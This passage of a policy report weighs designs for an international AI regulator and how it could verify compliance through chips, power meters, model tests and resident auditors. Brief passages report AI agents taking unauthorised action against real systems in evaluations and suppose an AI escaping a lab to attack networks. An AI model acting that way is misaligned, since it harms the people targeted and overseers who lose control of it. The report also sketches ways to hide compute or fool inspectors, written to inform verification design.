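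To check compliance, intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, with help from supply records, power consumption data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Interviews with researchers would help enforce the limits on research. Members would pressure holdouts through export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt a superintelligence project if necessary.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed treaty the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and authoritarian governments might abuse some of the powers. They also say the political will for it does not exist, and they offer a staged version that governments could begin with.

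The designs make very different demands on governments:

| Design | Whose consent it needs | What officials would check | What could follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 call | Nobody's yet | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues; Trager) | Any group of willing states to start | National regulation, with data from companies | Listing, import bans, loss of chips and equipment |
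| International AI Agency (Belfield) | The countries that make chips, then those that buy them | National regulation, then data centres | Loss of advanced chips |
| Halt to superintelligence (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Chips, how people use them, and research | Sanctions, visa bans, disruption of projects |

### The United States

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The Jakarta Post reported that Trump had vowed on the Saturday before the UN gathering not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry.

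Chatham House, a British research institute, attributes the US position to incentives. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself at any time, so it has nothing to gain from sharing the decision with other countries. At present it would rather protect them from regulation altogether. Under the earlier model of why countries join and comply, the United States would gain little from membership, and few other countries could impose a penalty large enough to matter to it.

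The companies are less hostile to rules. In June and July 2026, the chief executives of the three leading American AI companies published plans for governing the technology. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed mandatory outside testing above a compute threshold, with legal power to block releases and fines based on revenue, according to Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI*. If Congress passed something similar, American law might meet much of an international standard before the government had agreed to one. This could make certification easier, since certification requires a country to have adequate rules, whatever its reasons for adopting them. Domestic law wouldn't help in the same way with a treaty that put a foreign official inside an American laboratory.

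### China

China did not sign the September call either, but says it wants international rules. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that governments should soon form a "consensus-based global governance framework" and that the UN had an important role. Fu also criticised the exclusive technology groups of the United States and its partners, and said every country should be free to choose its AI suppliers. That principle is hard to reconcile with a regime that bans imports from uncertified countries, unless China is sure of being certified.

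China also founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2026. It has 38 member countries, and its stated purpose is to increase cooperation and help developing countries build and use AI. All the founding members are partners in China's Belt and Road investment programme, according to the Prothom Alo column. The organization could give many governments a reason to stay out of a Western-led regulator, because it offers them technology and investment.

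China supports global rules, but not the measures that would matter most. Chatham House says that China cannot accept outside access to confidential training processes or to model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. An agency that only audited national regulators might avoid this problem. China also has commercial reasons to reject a slowdown. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, published in The Brussels Times, argues that Chinese developers are catching up and that China is adding power stations much faster than the United States. A halt now would come just as those advantages were starting to help China.

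### The incident line

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026 and agreed on a hotline to alert each other to high-risk AI incidents. A warning could help if an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory and began attacking American networks, since the American government might otherwise assume that China had ordered the attack. But the hotline gives neither government the right to inspect the other, and it doesn't limit what either may build.

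Trump showed no interest in doing more. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to The Irish Times. By December, in Trager's judgement, the two countries had made only weak attempts to cooperate on safety, and mutual distrust overshadowed their talks. He sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of development, which Scher and colleagues' proposal would require.

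### Starting without the great powers

Middle powers could try to regulate American and Chinese companies without the consent of the US or Chinese government. In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU members pool access to their markets. An AI company could sell there only if it accepted testing before release and independent audits. The participating governments would also share testing facilities and incident reports, and try to agree on common limits before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, according to PYMNTS.

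The legal basis is sound because a government can set conditions for products sold on its own territory, just as a country can inspect a ship in its ports even if the ship's flag state never ratified the treaty. Building the coalition is harder. India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil did not sign the September call at launch, though it demanded far less of them than the coalition would.

A market coalition would also have to withstand American pressure. Trager thinks both the United States and China would probably join his proposed body, especially if their trading partners did. But American threats against supporters of the IMO's climate rules are a discouraging precedent. The State Department is already preparing to press allies in its own AI initiatives to take sides, according to a Reuters report cited in the Prothom Alo column. Middle powers that buy most of their AI and chips from American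 companies would have to decide how much of that supply to risk.

### Sovereignty

Critics of a slowdown argue that distrust would defeat it even if the US and Chinese governments both wanted one. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it couldn't verify Beijing's compliance, or whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead. States increasingly associate AI with military advantage and even survival, so each government would assume the worst about the other.

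Scher and colleagues agree about the distrust and propose verification, including support for each country's independent efforts to check on the other. They also argue that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Supporters of certification would ask less of governments, each of which would keep control of its own companies and inspectors. But certification would protect the sovereignty of the United States much better than that of Kenya, because a country that needed foreign chips would have little real freedom to refuse the standards, just as small countries have little freedom to ignore the FATF.

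Some of this would depend on who runs the body. Trager and colleagues want a board that includes technical experts, civil society and members from countries without frontier companies. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has suggested a UN framework convention like the one on climate change, which would give every state a say from the start.

### Delay

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, calls the September initiative too hesitant. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said negotiating a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argued that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. In his view, the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would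 soon end the irresponsible behavior.

National enforcement could come sooner than a global regulator, and a government could pursue both. But national enforcement would do little about a Chinese company that served only its home market, and Spielkamp's plan still needs a willing American government.

Trager responds to concerns about delay by saying that states could set up the body he proposes within months. The FATF's history partly supports him. Its members wrote standards quickly, but it took more than ten years to start pressuring non-compliant countries by naming them. A framework convention would probably be even slower, because it would leave most of the detailed rules for later negotiations.

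An older objection is that one body could never do all this work. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American research institute, wrote that the search for a single global institution had faded and that many experts expected several overlapping ones. By the end of 2026, the Paris call, the Chinese organisation and the incident line fitted that forecast quite well. Overlapping bodies are easier to create, but developers and governments could choose the most lenient one, as shipowners do when they register ships under the flags of countries with looser rules.

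### Entrenched incumbents

International rules might also protect the companies that already lead. Tech Policy Press criticizes the United States for basing its AI governance on executive power and corporate plans, without a treaty or a vote. The Brussels Times raises a similar concern about Amodei's September call for slower AI development, which the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed. A slowdown that also bound China would preserve the American lead, and Amodei openly combined the idea with tighter export controls. China's foreign ministry dismissed his call as fearmongering.

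That motive is a good reason to examine who writes the standards, but it does not make the safety concerns false. For example, two of the 2023 certification proposal's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, though the paper says it does not necessarily represent their employers' views.

Belfield answers that a high compute threshold would spare small firms, because only companies that spend enormous sums on training would have to comply, and compliance would cost them a small share of what they already spend. This argument holds as long as the threshold stays well above the compute newcomers need. It does not apply to the proposed halt, which would let people keep using current AI but ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that had already trained a larger model could keep selling it, and no competitor could legally train one of the same size.

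## What an AI regulator could inspect and what it could withhold

Whichever design governments chose, a regulator would have to find out what AI developers were doing and deter them from breaking the rules. Its staff could examine a country's laws, its chips and data centres, records of training runs, or finished models. They could also interview a company's employees and read its files.

| What officials examine | What they would learn | What they would miss | Closest existing tool |
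|---|---|---|---|
| National laws | Whether a government can regulate its developers | Whether it does | ICAO and FATF reviews |
| Chips and data centres | How much computing power a country has, and where | Small or hidden sites, and what people use the chips for | IAEA accounting for nuclear material |
| Records of training runs | How much computing went into each model | Runs at undeclared sites | IAEA cameras and record checks |
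| Finished models | Some dangerous abilities | Abilities nobody tested for | OPCW sample analysis |
| Staff, files and experiments | What a company is trying to build | Projects kept outside the company | Arms inspectors living beside a missile factory |

### Evaluators without powers

National laws are the easiest to check because they are public. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied places with large markets or regional influence but no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Of the 136 provisions they found on testing AI or verifying claims about it, only six were in binding law, and 90 allowed or required self-assessment.

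Eleven of the 20 jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute tests only the frontier models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot make a company change them. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and can fine developers that don't. South Korea may have a similar rule, but Schwab and colleagues describe it inconsistently.

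If a body that certified countries required a regulator with the power to fine developers or stop a release, few of the 20 would therefore pass. It could instead accept institutes that can only test and advise, but then its certificate would mean little.

Many governments have aviation laws but too few inspectors, whereas several have people who can evaluate AI but no law empowering them to do so. The legal gap should be easier to fix, since a legislature can grant powers faster than a ministry can train specialists. But bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria that would require testing had not passed by the end of July 2026. The study also leaves out the United States and China, whose certificates would matter most, since a regulator in Nairobi can't stop a training run in California, whatever its powers at home.

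### Counting chips

Chips are the part of AI that most resembles nuclear material, because inspectors can count them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. A chip's location can be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has matched only 15 percent of the chips to specific data centres, although it looked only for large sites.

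Satellites can usually find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Such a site needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. A site with 1,000 H100s has the same kind of cooling as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

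Whether satellite detection is good enough depends on the compute threshold. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a site with 10,000 chips needs about four months to reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In the same time, the container with 100 chips could reach 10²⁴, the limit in the proposed halt to superintelligence. Satellites might therefore help enforce the higher threshold but would be almost useless for the lower one.

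These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with up to 100,000 H100s, though they think one that large would be hard to hide. A site of that size would draw about 130 megawatts, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a state might generate that much covertly with a reactor like those on aircraft carriers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could also look for hidden rooms in known data centres.

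*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ten checks on chips that an exporter has already sold, all of which could be ready in about a year. Inspectors could ask an owner to send back a randomly chosen chip at short notice. They could also time how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted computer. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 500 km away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer.

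On-site visits are more thorough, but a determined smuggler can fool inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the smugglers filled a site with non-working server copies with serial-number stickers, and one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. IAEA inspectors check for dummy fuel rods to guard against the same trick.

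### Checking training runs

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are doing. A company could keep records of each training run, and inspectors could rerun part of the work to see if the results match. They could also compare the company's declarations with what its chips can do, much as the IAEA balances a plant's plutonium accounts:

unexplained computing = capacity of the chips − declared training − other declared work

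At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. A 4 percent error in the accounts would be about 10²⁴ operations, which is enough for a whole run that the proposed halt would forbid but only 1 percent of Belfield's threshold. Chips often sit idle or wait for data, so the real error could easily be larger.

A regulator could use a power meter to detect large training runs without relying on the company's records. During such a run, the chips repeatedly calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Answering users' questions doesn't produce this rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found, using simulated data, that a meter outside the operator's control could detect large runs, usually within a day, even when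 the operator tried to disguise them. The most effective disguise also made training much less efficient. Results at a real data centre may be worse, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could set off false alarms. The meter also can't show what the model is learning.

### Testing finished models

Testers can ask a model to write an attack on a computer network or explain how to make a dangerous virus. But they can't test for every harm, and a small change in the wording of a question can change the result. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the British institute's view that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

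A low score on a biology test is easier to interpret than a high one. A model that fails probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but a model that passes may not be able to help either, since making one takes more than knowledge. A controlled trial with non-experts would be more convincing, though it would take longer. Some proposals would instead require developers to prove that a model is safe, which they cannot do with current tests.

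Governments have also required tests without saying what counts as passing. Schwab and colleagues found that most provisions that name a safety test give no threshold. Outside evaluators say their access to models is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks. Testing also carries risks. In July 2026 the British institute reported 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

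### Auditors inside companies

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would work beside the staff, question them about their research and have read-only access to messages, code and records of experiments, most of which companies already keep for their own use. With that access, inspectors could enforce rules that they could not check with satellites or power meters, such as a ban on AI systems that develop their successors without human supervision.

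The Australian Institute of International Affairs published the opposite view: "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor." This is true of finished models. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, the store is 8 kg short, but copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so no accounting method can show how many copies exist. The objection is weaker against resident auditors, who would watch people, chips and experiments while a company was building the model.

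Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. AI Frontiers argues that AI companies are so easy to spy on that official access would do them little further harm. But a government that tolerates some theft may still refuse to hand over everything. Managed access, which protects secrets in chemical plants, would help less with AI, because a company's training recipe may itself be what the rules restrict.

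Auditors also see only the companies they are in. A government could move a project to a military laboratory, so AI Frontiers proposes adding chip tracking to find projects outside the declared companies.

### What nuclear and arms inspections suggest

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, took 24 tools the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI equivalent of each. The assessment considered how hard the tool would be to build, whether it needed international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could be ready. Krawec discusses three in detail:

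- **A database of public information (high feasibility).** IAEA software collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Analysts then check the entries. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without anyone's permission.
- **Voluntary reports (medium).** Some states tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about uranium exports. AI companies could likewise publish more about incidents, misuse and outside audits.
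- **A hardware inventory (low).** Companies would confidentially list every chip and server in a data centre, as nuclear plants list their material. This requires an official body with the power to demand the list.

The most feasible of the three is also the least able to detect cheating, because it relies on information people have already made public. Krawec proposes combining sources, as the IAEA does, so that a false statement in one is likely to conflict with another. A public database would therefore be more useful if companies also had to submit inventories.

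*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines who does the inspecting, using an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Under one such treaty, about 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left. In treaties with more members, an international body did the inspecting 47 percent of the time. These bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

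On this basis, they recommend a new international inspectorate for AI. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government would have to accuse another.

The automatic trigger is sensible, since no state has ever requested a challenge inspection at the OPCW. But governments would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an anomaly, and a false alarm could send foreign inspectors into a sensitive site. The treaty counts show what negotiators accepted and don't measure whether it worked. If the first serious agreement is between the United States and China, the counts suggest that the two countries would inspect each other.

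Andersson Sundén and colleagues also identify two practical problems. One is pay, since IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The other is that AI changes so quickly that inspectors would constantly have to revise their methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says visits to data centres are possible now, but cites a finding that the strictest kind of audit, designed to catch active deception, is not yet feasible.

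### Who controls chipmaking

A regulator would have few supplies of its own to withhold, so it would depend on the governments that have power over the suppliers. A few companies dominate the main stages of chipmaking:

| Stage | Main companies | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia and others | United States |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
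| Making and packaging advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

Taiwan could stop most production of advanced AI chips almost at once. The Netherlands could block new chipmaking machines and maintenance, but existing factories would keep running for a while. South Korea has less control on its own because Micron, an American company, also makes the memory that AI chips need.

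Installed computing power is just as concentrated. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters by performance and China about 15 percent. In 2024, researchers found public cloud centres with AI chips in only 30 countries.

### Withholding chips, cloud services and markets

The United States already withholds chips from China, and on 19 November 2026 it extended the controls to rented computing. Chinese companies had been able to use chips they could not import by renting them in other countries' data centres. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs an American licence for advanced chips if it provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote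 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

A global regulator could use the same method, since a data centre that needs new chips has a strong reason to check its customers. But *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) gives national security as the rule's purpose. The United States would have to agree to use the rule on behalf of an international body, and it currently opposes having one.

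Denying a company access to a market is a weaker threat than it appears. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers a full risk assessment and others very little. The threat of a ban would then improve the documents but not the model. The counterargument is that safety measures built into a model during training are expensive to vary by country, so a strict market can set the standard for all. Both arguments may be right, in which case a coalition of markets should demand changes to the model itself.

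### What export controls have achieved

Smuggling is common enough to matter for a strict limit on AI development. American authorities broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or less than 0.03 percent of the world total. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days but would need nearly eight months for 10²⁶. The total amount of smuggling is unknown, because court records include only the smugglers who were caught.

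Avellar and Grunewald say that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, is short of money and modern technology. They would like chip exporters and independent auditors to do more of the checking.

Companies can also make up for the chips they can't buy by using more chips of a lower grade or finding more efficient methods. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came close to the leading American models despite the controls, though its developer might have built a better one with more chips.

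China's own chipmaking is the longer-term threat to this kind of sanction. The Australian Institute of International Affairs cites the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which made an advanced processor for a Huawei phone within a year of tighter American controls. But making a phone chip is much easier than making competitive AI chips by the million. In 2026 ASML was still the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, which it is barred from selling to China. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would further restrict the sale and servicing of ASML's older machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). The bill's supporters evidently think Chinese factories still depend on those older machines.

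The controls have therefore probably limited China's computing power without stopping Chinese companies from building strong models. They also give China a reason to stop depending on foreign suppliers, so a regulator's threat could work less well each time it was used.

### The San Francisco Declaration

In the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners promised to protect the technology and infrastructure behind AI supply chains. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration's text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), provides for working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. It contains no sanctions and no requirement to test models.

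The group includes several of the countries a regulator would need, but Taiwan and the Netherlands were not among the first signatories. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later. VOA (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed and exclusive groups.

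Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Israel had just signed, but signing did not exempt them from American controls. The rule that took effect four days later requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, and notes that the rule also disrupts chip designers based in Israel. A regulator that wanted the three countries' help would probably have to offer them more reliable access to chips than this rule does.

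### Detecting a breach in time

Even a heavy penalty can come too late. Suppose a company secretly starts a forbidden training run that takes four months, and rivals need another six months to match the result. Suppose also that officials need three months after discovering the run to agree on a response and shut down the data centre.

| How officials find out | Months until discovery | Months until shutdown | Months of advantage gained |
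|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter at a declared site | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Audit halfway through the year | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Whistleblower at a hidden site | 12 | 15 | 6 |

The meter lets officials stop the training run a month before it ends. The audit lets them act only after the company has used the model for five months. The whistleblower's report leads to a shutdown five months after rivals have caught up.

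Political delay would cancel the benefit of the meter. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2026, 15 months after finding it in non-compliance. If an AI regulator took that long, even a company caught on the first day would keep its full six-month advantage.

Withholding chips is even slower to take effect, because a company can keep using the ones it has. The threat could deter a company that expected to need new chips soon, but it would not stop a training run already under way. Six months may also be too low an estimate of the gain, because the company's lead could grow if the new model sped up its research.

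### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so abilities that a regulator restricts at a leading company may soon be freely available. No inspector can visit every computer with a copy, and cutting off chips does not delete copies that people already have.

Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Gomes cites the British institute's finding that this takes minutes and a few dozen training examples. Companies that let customers retrain their closed models face a similar problem, but they can withdraw access.

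Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models would make poorer countries more dependent on foreign companies and push use into places nobody can monitor. Gomes prefers safeguards built into chips to record or limit what the chips run. These safeguards would do little about the millions of chips already in use or about smaller models, which run on ordinary computers.

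The best opportunity to regulate an open-weight model is therefore before its release, while the developer still needs a large data centre and has the only copy. Regulating at that stage requires the consent of the developer's government. The United States has moved away from controlling the models themselves. The November rule that tightened controls on chips also removed an earlier export control on model weights.

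### Distance from the core

The AI companies that most need regulation are in the United States and China, while the states easiest to pressure are elsewhere. Brazil and Malaysia depend on American technology for advanced chips but have no frontier developer to restrain. A regulator should have less influence over states that are distant, in the sense of having low market dependence, and that description therefore fits the United States better than Brazil or Malaysia.

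American companies need Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, so in theory those two governments could demand that American developers accept inspection, but Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence. The Netherlands and France oppose the MATCH Act, which shows that allies will resist when American controls threaten their own companies. However, refusing to restrict sales to China is a much smaller step than restricting sales to the United States.

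European leaders have begun to treat dependence on foreign technology as a danger in itself. Ursula von der Leyen said in December 2026 that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Eight large European companies announced joint projects in chip design and computing that month. If such efforts succeed, Europe will be harder to threaten with a loss of access, but better able to insist on its own safety rules.

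China has already lost access to many of the supplies a regulator might threaten to withhold, because of its political distance from the United States. Foreign governments could instead offer to sell it advanced chips in return for inspections, as they offered Iran sanctions relief in 2015. But those chips would help Chinese developers catch up, and the United States would have to trust the inspections enough to take that risk.
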